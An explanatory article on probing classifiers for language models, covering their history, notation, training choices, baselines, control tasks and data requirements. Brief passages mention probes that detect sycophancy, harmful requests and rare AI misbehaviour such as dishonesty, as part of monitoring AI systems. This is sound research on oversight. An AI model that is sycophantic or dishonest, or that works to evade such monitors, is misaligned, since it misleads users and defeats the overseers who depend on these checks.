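# Probing classifiers for language models, and how they differ from evaluation by fine-tuning

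## What a probing classifier is and where the method came from

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and predicts some property of the material the network has processed. Researchers use probes mainly on language models. A typical probe takes the numbers a model has computed for a sentence and predicts whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. The model stays fixed throughout, so if the probe predicts well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the numbers carried information about tense in some form.

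Probing dates from about 2015. It developed alongside a more common way of evaluating language models, fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a practical task and reporting its score. Researchers have argued ever since about what a probe's success means and whether it is useful to people who build models.

### Language models and their representations

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then converts each number into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through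 a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the surrounding text. For example, the first vector for "bat" may carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and the animal features may drop out in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

A representation is the vector that a model computes for a token or a text at a given layer, also called a "hidden state" or an "activation". A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how each layer turns incoming vectors into outgoing ones. Unlike representations, weights stay the same from text to text. A probe takes representations as its input and does not change the model's weights.

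Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the model receives enormous amounts of ordinary text and predicts the next token or, in the case of BERT (a Google model from 2018), tokens hidden at random places in the passage. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the weights in the same way on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Developers working with models like BERT usually add a small new layer on top of the last one to produce the task's labels, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explainability for Large Language Models*. Today's chat assistants are also fine-tuned, on instructions and human ratings, but in discussions of probing,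 "fine-tuning" nearly always means adapting a model to one labelled task.

### The probe in notation

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method in the following notation. The original model, f, maps an input x to an output ŷ, and its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe, g, maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a guess at the property z. If f is a language model, then x is a stretch of text, ŷ is a set of probabilities for the next token, and z might be the tense of the main verb. A researcher trains g on texts labeled with the correct value of z, which changes only g's coefficients and leaves f frozen.

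In the simplest case g is a linear probe. For a property with two values it computes

score = w · f_l(x) + b

where w holds one coefficient for each number in the representation and b is a constant. A positive score might mean "past" and a negative one "present". More elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

Belinkov writes a probe's performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the original model, D_O is the data used to train f, and D_P is the probing data. An accuracy of, say, 87.8 per cent therefore depends on all four, not just on the model. The probe uses the representation f_l(x) but not the model's own prediction ŷ, so a good score for g shows that the property can be extracted from the representation, but not whether f uses it.

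### Early probes, 2015 to 2018

The first probes were a response to dissatisfaction with "downstream" evaluation. Researchers around 2015 usually studied word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector regardless of context. They often compared two sets of embeddings by plugging each into a larger system, such as a parser, and seeing which helped more. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, objected that such evaluations give little insight into what the embeddings contribute. He trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, gender, case, number, tense and grammatical relations from its vector alone. The study covered seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, though not every language had every feature.

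Köhn compared each accuracy with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one was the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The upper one was the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent label, since a word like "put" can be in more than one tense and a single fixed vector cannot distinguish them. The better embeddings came close to the upper reference point on all the tasks, and one popular kind reached 94.4 per cent on part of speech. A linear classifier of Köhn's type divides the vector space into one convex region per class, so high accuracy means that the words of a class lie in a single region.

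In the same year Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), tried the same thing with facts about the world. They took word vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities and trained logistic regressions, a standard form of linear classifier, to predict entries in the knowledge base Freebase, such as economic output, membership of organisations and fertility rates. Tested on places left out of training, the classifiers had around 30 per cent less error than a baseline that guessed the average or majority value. They did best on latitude and longitude, where a country's predicted rank was off by about 7 per cent of the list's length, against 30 per cent for the baseline. They could recover facts reflected in how people write about a place, but not arbitrary ones such as a country's numeric ISO code, on which they did slightly worse than the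 baseline.

Earlier machine translation systems had grammatical structure built in, whereas neural ones learned to translate from pairs of sentences alone. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a neural translator to find out what grammar it had learned. Belinkov counts this study, along with the two studies of word embeddings, among the earliest work of this kind.

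The method took a settled form in research on sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. This research also provided the clearest case against relying on downstream scores. In SICK, a popular benchmark of the time, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, point out that a system can identify 86.4 per cent of the contradictions just by detecting negation. It can therefore do well on SICK without its vectors recording who did what to whom.

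Ettinger and colleagues built a test in which every sentence contained the word "school", some sentences were active and some passive, and the classifier had to tell whether the school was performing the action or undergoing it. Two embedding methods that average the vectors of a sentence's words scored about 48 per cent, no better than guessing, because an average discards word order. Skip-Thought, a network that processes the words in sequence, scored 91 per cent. All three methods had scored 100 per cent on the simpler question of whether "school" occurred in a sentence. Ettinger and colleagues liken the procedure to decoding brain activity in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on recordings to find out what information the recordings contain.

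Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) also found downstream comparison "very coarse-grained". In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, they tested for basic properties of a sentence, namely its length, the words in it and their order. Classifiers given averaged word vectors predicted sentence length with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing the most common length, although nothing in how the vectors were made was meant to record length. Adi and colleagues attributed most of this to arithmetic. Averaging more vectors tends to bring the result closer to zero, so the size of the average indicates the sentence's length. This result is a warning that a property can be extractable from a representation as a side effect.

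Two years later, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, assembled ten such tests and called them "probing tasks". They range from predicting sentence length and the depth of the parse tree to detecting a noun or verb that has been replaced with an unsuitable one. Each task has 100,000 training sentences. The researchers kept the questions simple because simple questions are easier to control. In the tense task, for example, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the classifier cannot rely on memorized verbs. Averaged word vectors still did very well on this task, apparently because most verbs in a sentence share a tense. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense.

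Work on images also uses the word "probe" for the classifier itself. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of vision networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers.

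Alain and Bengio explain this by saying that the layers rearrange the information about the photograph until a linear classifier can use it, since a layer cannot add information that the layer below did not pass on. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, not whether the information is there at all. Alain and Bengio also proposed using probes to debug faulty networks and to follow the progress of training.

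### Fine-tuning scores and the complaint about probing

While probing spread as a research method, researchers still judged models mainly by their scores on downstream tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) organised this practice by collecting nine existing English tasks into a benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, and some are deliberately small to favour systems that already have general knowledge of language. Entrants ran their systems on the test data and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored each task and ranked the systems by their average score. The correct test answers for some tasks had never been public.

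GLUE accepts any method that can produce answers for all nine tasks, so it does not require fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues' baselines predate BERT. But BERT and its successors made fine-tuning evaluation standard, in which researchers pretrain a model once, fine-tune it on each task, and report the scores. This approach dominated for models of up to roughly a billion weights. Scores rose so fast that, as Keller and Eisenmann recount, GLUE was soon close to its ceiling and harder benchmarks were needed.

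Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) contrast probing with fine-tuning in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. Developers use fine-tuning scores to compare models and improve how they build them. Fine-tuning data resemble what the model will meet in use, and they should include awkward cases. A probing dataset isolates one ability and can be much smaller, because a probe has far fewer parameters to fit than a whole model. The paper describes probing as lightweight and post hoc, meaning that it takes little compute and is done after the model is finished. Its findings, however insightful, "appear disjointed from the development of models".

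This was a fair description of practice in 2022. Belinkov had written the year before that few probing experiments had successfully led to a better model. But it describes how people had used probes, not the limits of what probes can do, and Zhu and colleagues go on to test whether probe accuracies can predict fine-tuning scores. Practice has also changed since then. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code with compressed language models, describes the now usual arrangement of a linear probe after each layer. It cites work that uses such probes to improve a model's performance or to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

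### Two practices under one name

"Probing" can also mean testing a model without a classifier. Zhao and colleagues call this parameter-free probing, as distinct from classifier-based probing, and in it researchers look directly at the model's outputs. They may check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, or which words it ranks highest for a blank in a sentence. When the test consists of questions or blanks to fill, "prompt-based probing" is the plainer name.

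Probing and prompting both leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A trained probe may find a property in a middle layer that never affects the output. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. Prompting involves no such training, but a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. Zhao and colleagues note that a prompting method can also exploit regularities in training data, which makes it hard to say how much factual knowledge the model has.

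Two works often listed as probing results test models with prompts, without training a classifier on their representations. Zhu and colleagues credit probing with uncovering common-sense knowledge, citing the 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues that introduced the LAMA test, and some ability to reason about space and time, citing PROST, by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021). LAMA consists of factual statements with a word missing, and PROST of multiple-choice questions about the physical world. Their results are therefore evidence about how models answer prompts, and only indirectly about what the layers contain.

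## How a probe is built and trained, step by step

Unlike testing a model with prompts, training a probe requires access to the vectors the model computes on the way to its answer, so researchers outside the big AI companies mostly probe models whose weights are public. Once they have the vectors, they train a small classifier on them with ordinary supervised learning. Several choices in this process can change the conclusion, and they come up in roughly the following order.

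### The property and the texts

The researcher first needs a property with definite values and a set of texts labelled with those values. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, to test how much of this labelling a linear probe could recover from seven open models.

A probe's accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move. The board was the same in both cases, so a low score may only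 mean that the researcher defined the property in the wrong terms.

Unbalanced labels can also make accuracy misleading. In the emotion data, 12,823 comments are neutral and only 39 express grief, so a probe that labelled every comment neutral would be right 35 per cent of the time. Iyer and colleagues therefore report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives grief as much weight as neutral. The F1 score for grief, for example, combines the share of comments labelled grief that are correct and the share of grief comments the probe finds, and it is high only if both shares are high.

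### Running the model and storing the vectors

The researcher runs each text through the frozen model once and saves the vectors from the layers of interest. Because the model's weights never change, the researcher can reuse these vectors to train every later probe, which is the main reason probing takes less computation than fine-tuning.

The files can still be large. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes on 86,800 prompts to recognise harmful requests. One of their models has 5,376 numbers in each representation, so saving one vector per prompt takes about 470 million numbers, or nearly 2 gigabytes. Saving a vector for every token multiplies that by the average number of tokens in a prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that training on long texts raised their costs more than tenfold.

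Small mistakes at this stage can go unnoticed. Many models expect a special marker at the start of each text, and Yen (2026) warns in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that accidentally inserting it twice can change a probe's results.

### Which token, and which layer

A text of 50 tokens gives 50 vectors per layer, and a simple probe takes only one as input. In most current language models, a token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and many studies use it for that reason. Others average all the vectors (mean pooling) or take the largest value in each dimension across all the vectors (max pooling). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to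 outliers. In that paper's tests, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

For a linear probe, scoring the average of the token vectors gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. The order matters for max pooling, and so does the token position where the probe was fitted. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares scoring the last token with taking the highest score over all tokens. Taking the highest score was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 in AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But the directions were fitted on last tokens only, so the result shows that a direction fitted at one position may work badly at others. It doesn't show how well max pooling works with a probe trained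 for it.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It has two trained vectors, q and v. If h_t is the representation of token t, then

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t)

The first line turns each token's match with q into a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The second line scores each token with v and takes the weighted average. Suppose a text has two tokens with v-scores of 4 and 0. Mean pooling gives a score of 2. If the tokens' matches with q are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is about 3.5. Kramár and colleagues found that such probes raise too many false alarms on very long texts. They got better results with a version that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several trained vectors.

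Researchers usually train a separate probe on each of several layers and compare them. Middle layers often work best. The survey of linear representation cites work on a 28-layer model in which probes for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers of another 28-layer model, Llama-3.2-3B. Their linear probe's F1 on validation data (multiplied by 100, like all their figures) was 94.99 at layer 8, 95.52 at layer 12 and 94.23 at layer 24. The peak at layer 12 was small, and they could not have known in advance where it would be.

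### Fitting the probe

The standard linear probe is a logistic regression. Let h_i be the stored vector for text i, and let z_i be 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe turns its score into a probability,

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and training looks for the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i [z_i log p_i + (1 − z_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

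The sum is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The last term is the L2 regularization penalty, which is the sum of the squared coefficients in w, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. The L1 penalty uses absolute values instead of squares and pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Because a penalty treats all coefficients alike, researchers often first rescale each number in the representation to have the same spread.

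One can also skip the optimisation. The mean-difference rule takes the average vector of each class, μ₁ and μ₀, and sets

w = μ₁ − μ₀

with the threshold halfway between the two averages. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a refinement that multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together. This gives less weight to directions in which the vectors are widely scattered anyway, and it amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a much older statistical method.

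Here is the simple rule applied to a toy model whose representations have only two numbers. Two past-tense sentences have the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two present-tense sentences have (0, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, 0). The second number gets no weight because its average is the same in both classes. The point midway between the averages is (1.5, 1.5), which scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 3, so the threshold is 3. A new sentence with the vector (2, 0) scores 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classes it as past tense.

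The penalty in logistic regression keeps the coefficients from growing without limit, as the same four points show. With w = (2, 0) and b = −3, the probe classifies all four correctly and the cross-entropy is 0.181. Doubling both to (4, 0) and −6 changes no classification but lowers the cross-entropy to 0.065, because the probe now assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels. Doubling again lowers it further, so without a penalty the coefficients would keep growing. With λ = 0.01, the first doubling instead raises the total of cross-entropy and penalty from 0.221 to 0.225. Real representations have thousands of numbers, and when there are fewer training texts than numbers, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever the labels. The penalty then largely determines which of the many probes that fit is chosen.

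### Validation, testing and two common mistakes

The researcher still has to choose λ, the layer and the pooling method, and needs separate data to do so. Researchers usually split their data into training data to fit the probes, validation data to choose among them, and test data for the final score. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training prompts for validation, tried six penalty strengths for the linear probe, and reported results on 1,700 test prompts. With less data, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the texts into, say, five groups (folds) and hold out each one in turn.

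The validation score cannot replace the test score. On the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, the linear probe that did best in validation had an F1 of 97.83 there and 88.03 on the test prompts. Most of that gap is probably because the validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts.

A common mistake is to try many layers and report the one with the best test score. Some of that layer's lead will be luck, and the same test data can't be used to detect this. In Oldfield and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 does best on the validation set and has a test F1 of 84.84. Someone choosing by test score would have picked layer 10 and reported 85.23.

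Choosing the layer on test data can inflate a probe's score, by an amount that varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models of brain recordings rather than text, finds that choosing the layer without test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on test data. The figures for language models are smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds that, compared with a procedure that keeps selection strictly separate from testing, one that doesn't scored 0.005 higher on one model and 0.026 lower on another. An older result that relies on a layer chosen on test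 data therefore still has some value, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in such a result means little.

Even a layer chosen properly on validation data can be the wrong one if the probe is meant for different data. Yen trained a probe on question-answering examples to detect when a passage contradicts what a model remembers, then applied it to a model splitting biographies into separate claims. On the question-answering data, the probe was more accurate at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). On one contrast in the biographies, its AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, although random directions could reach about 0.91 at layer 28.

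The other mistake is to let near-copies of the same item fall on both sides of the split. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a probe on the vectors for items in a model's vocabulary, where "dog" and "Dog" are separate items. A random split can put one in training and the other in the test, so anyone training such a probe should repeat the analysis with all forms of a word kept together, as that paper does. Sentences made from templates need the same care. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses sentences that differ only in a phrase such as "man" or "woman", and keeps every sentence with the same context in one fold.

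Leakage usually raises scores, but Yen found a case where it lowered them. The question-answering examples came in pairs with nearly identical wording and opposite labels. After a random split, the training data often contained a test item's near-duplicate with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The effect of grouping has to be measured, since it sometimes changes almost nothing. In the two models for which *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives figures, grouping moved AUROC from 0.995 to 0.996 and from 0.995 to 0.992.

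Grouping folds by prompt does not help when the classes differ in wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a test set where, even with grouped folds, a word-counting classifier could predict the labels from the prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe that does well on such a set may have learned little more than vocabulary. Running a word-counting classifier on the raw text first takes little compute, and it belongs with the other checks on a probe's score, such as control tasks and description length.

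### What a bigger probe buys

A probe can also be nonlinear. A multilayer probe is a small neural network that passes the representation through one or more intermediate layers, and it can find patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Oldfield and colleagues compared linear and multilayer probes on harmful requests, using layer 40 of the Gemma 3 model. The linear probe had 5,377 parameters, one for each number in the representation plus the constant, and reached an F1 of 86.86. The multilayer probe had 1,382,147 parameters, 257 times as many, and reached 88.20, which is 1.34 points higher.

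Even this small gain depends on the layer. When the researchers used validation data to choose between two layers for each model, the gap changed as follows.

| Model | Linear probe, test F1 | Multilayer probe, test F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | −0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | +1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | +0.53 |

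On Gemma, moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 gained 1.17 points, nearly as much as the extra 1.4 million parameters had gained at layer 40. For this task, a researcher would do better to search the layers before enlarging the probe. The comparison is less informative about properties that a model encodes nonlinearly, because a linear probe could miss most of the information. A larger probe also makes a good score harder to interpret, since the probe may have learned more of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations.

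### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to improve a probe is to change its input. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. If so, a probe built on a few features should need less data and be easier to understand.

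Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the Gemma-2-9B model. To build a sparse-autoencoder probe for each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the original representations. They wanted to know whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options improves test results when a researcher picks the best method for each task on validation data.

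With plenty of balanced data, the new probes were selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, and flipping some of the labels. The new probes had no overall advantage in any of these conditions. They also did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. A feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

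An earlier report had found a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce such an advantage with an unfair comparison, in which the sparse-autoencoder probes pooled over all the tokens while ordinary probes used only the last one. The sparse-autoencoder probes then did better on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent when both used the last token. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also pool, using an attention probe.

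The features helped the researchers find faults in datasets. For example, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to notice that, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find the punctuation pattern by running an ordinary logistic regression over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest. The features' remaining advantage is mostly convenience, since written descriptions of many of them are already online.

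### How much data a probe needs

The 2018 probing tasks each had 100,000 training sentences, but a researcher may sometimes have only three examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim were interested in monitoring AI systems for rare misbehaviour, where there are many examples of normal behaviour but few of misbehaviour. They used spam detection and a test of honesty as stand-ins, with between 1 and 150 positive examples.

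Keeping all the negatives worked better than discarding most of them to balance the classes. With 1 to 10 positives, it raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for honesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero. The benefit also did not clearly carry over from emails to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the probes caught a smaller share of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

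Synthetic examples also helped in moderation. Doubling the positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but expanding the set ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated emails. "Reliable" in the paper's title is therefore a strong claim, and the authors say that success on spam, which is an easy concept for a language model, does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour.

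A different question is how much data it takes to show that one probe beats another, or that one model's representations are better than another's. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a formula from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the probe that does best on n training examples falls short of the best possible accuracy by no more than

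√(2 log(2|F|/δ) / n)

where |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce. That number is finite because a computer stores each coefficient in 32 bits, which allows 2^32 values. For representations of D numbers, a linear probe has D + 1 coefficients, and the paper gives |F| as 2^32 × (D + 1). With D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10^−8, the formula then yields a reassuring 0.039.

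The count is wrong. Each coefficient can take any of its values independently of the others, so the possibilities multiply. Two coefficients with three values each make nine probes, not six. The correct number is (2^32)^(D + 1), and the same calculation then gives 1.67. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. With D = 768, the size of the smaller BERT model, it is 0.72, which is barely more useful. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 at D = 4,096 would take about 73 million examples instead of the 40,000 in the paper. The training-set sizes that the paper recommends for its own experiments come from the same formula, so they lose their theoretical support. In practice, probes do not need tens of millions of examples, because the bound covers the worst case over every possible setting of the coefficients.

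The paper's power analysis doesn't depend on the bound and is the part worth using. Power is the probability that an experiment of a given size will detect a difference that really exists, and 0.8 is the usual minimum. Zhu and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They repeatedly drew test sets of various sizes and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. A test set of 256 items was enough to tell BERT from a deliberately damaged copy on the task of noticing two swapped words. Telling BERT from averaged word vectors on verb tense took 4,096 items, and 1,024 were too few. Some differences were never detected. For example, about 16,400 items were not enough to tell a linear probe from a small multilayer probe on the swapped-words task. A researcher can run the same simulation on a pilot dataset before paying for more labels.

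### Why a weighted sum is enough

A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal representation, often recovers properties such as tense or emotion almost as well as a small neural network. This is surprising because a language model is a deep stack of nonlinear steps and isn't explicitly trained to represent these properties. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proposes an explanation based on how the models are built. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final representation. Its attention steps, which carry information from one token to another, also apply linear maps to what they carry. Information that has to pass through these maps must therefore be in a form that a linear map can use.

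Their central theorem formalizes this for the case where a linear part of the model reads a feature by computing w · h. All contexts with the same value of the feature must then give the same result, so their representations can differ only in directions that do not affect w · h. The feature therefore lies in the same set of directions in every context, and a probe can find it there. A second argument is that a model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its representations, so each token cannot have a direction to itself. Tokens need fewer dimensions if they share directions for what they have in common, such as being a country.

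The theorem assumes much of what it should explain, because it covers only "communicable" features, which are linearly decodable by definition. It does not show that tense, or any other given property, must be such a feature. An experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution to such problems, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So a network can solve a task without making the answer readable by a linear probe, and the output layer plausibly affects whether the answer is readable in this way. However, this was a two-layer model doing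 arithmetic, and other theorists attribute linear structure to next-token prediction and the training algorithm instead.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses sentence structure to describe a representation as a sum of parts, each of which binds a "filler", such as a particular noun, to a "role", such as subject or object. If different roles use sufficiently separate directions, one weighted sum can pick out the object and ignore everything else. The paper builds linear probes from this decomposition and compares their accuracy with that of probes trained in the usual way.

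## What a probe's score does and does not show

Belinkov uses the example of a probe that gets 87.8 per cent of its test examples right to ask what a researcher should compare a probe's score with. Without a comparison, that score could be little better than guessing or close to the best possible. Even a clearly high score may be due more to the probe or the test data than to the model.

### Baselines and upper bounds

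The simplest comparison is with Köhn's lower reference point, the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A score of 87.8 per cent is weak if the baseline is 85 per cent, but strong if it is 50 per cent.

Two other baselines keep the probe and change the representations. One uses static embeddings, the fixed word vectors of the first probing studies, to measure how accurate a probe can be without context. The other uses a network of the same design with random weights, to measure how accurate a probe can be without the model's training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports both for ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two further layers that take in context. A probe for part of speech was 91.3 per cent accurate on the embedding layer. On the next layer, it was 95.7 per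 cent accurate with random weights and 97.8 per cent with trained ones. Training that layer therefore roughly halved the errors, from 4.3 to 2.2 per cent, but accounted for only 2.1 of the 97.8 percentage points. Training made a larger difference for labelling phrases, for example as noun phrases, where the three accuracies were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4 per cent.

Random layers do this well because they still preserve information about which word is present and some information about its neighbours, and the probe learns the rest from labelled examples.

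For an upper bound, Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a separate model trained to predict the property directly from the text. If people score only 90 per cent on the same examples, a probe that scores 87.8 per cent is near that upper bound.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb because "walk" was usually a verb in training. The vector need not contain anything about the word's role in the sentence. To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task with random labels, which they called a control task.

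They used ELMo and a body of text in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, with common tags coming up more often, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout, for instance, and "walk" a number. These tags have nothing to do with grammar or context, so the probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its vector and remembering the tag. For words that don't occur in the training data, it can only guess. The measure is then

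selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang obtained these figures on ELMo's first context layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra parameters mostly added capacity to memorize. Cutting the intermediate layer to ten units removed much of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a popular method of restraining a network by switching off random parts of it during training, did not help, and selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The large probe also often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems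 Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of plurality and of being a name separately, then combined them itself.

Selectivity is less decisive on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control version gives each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A multilayer probe was 92.3 per cent accurate on the real task and 93.0 on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 but was only 89.0 per cent accurate. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might still choose a multilayer probe here, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

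Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first context layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. This is possibly because words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, so the probe there relies more on word identity. The probe's accuracy on an untrained network was within 0.3 points of its accuracy on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

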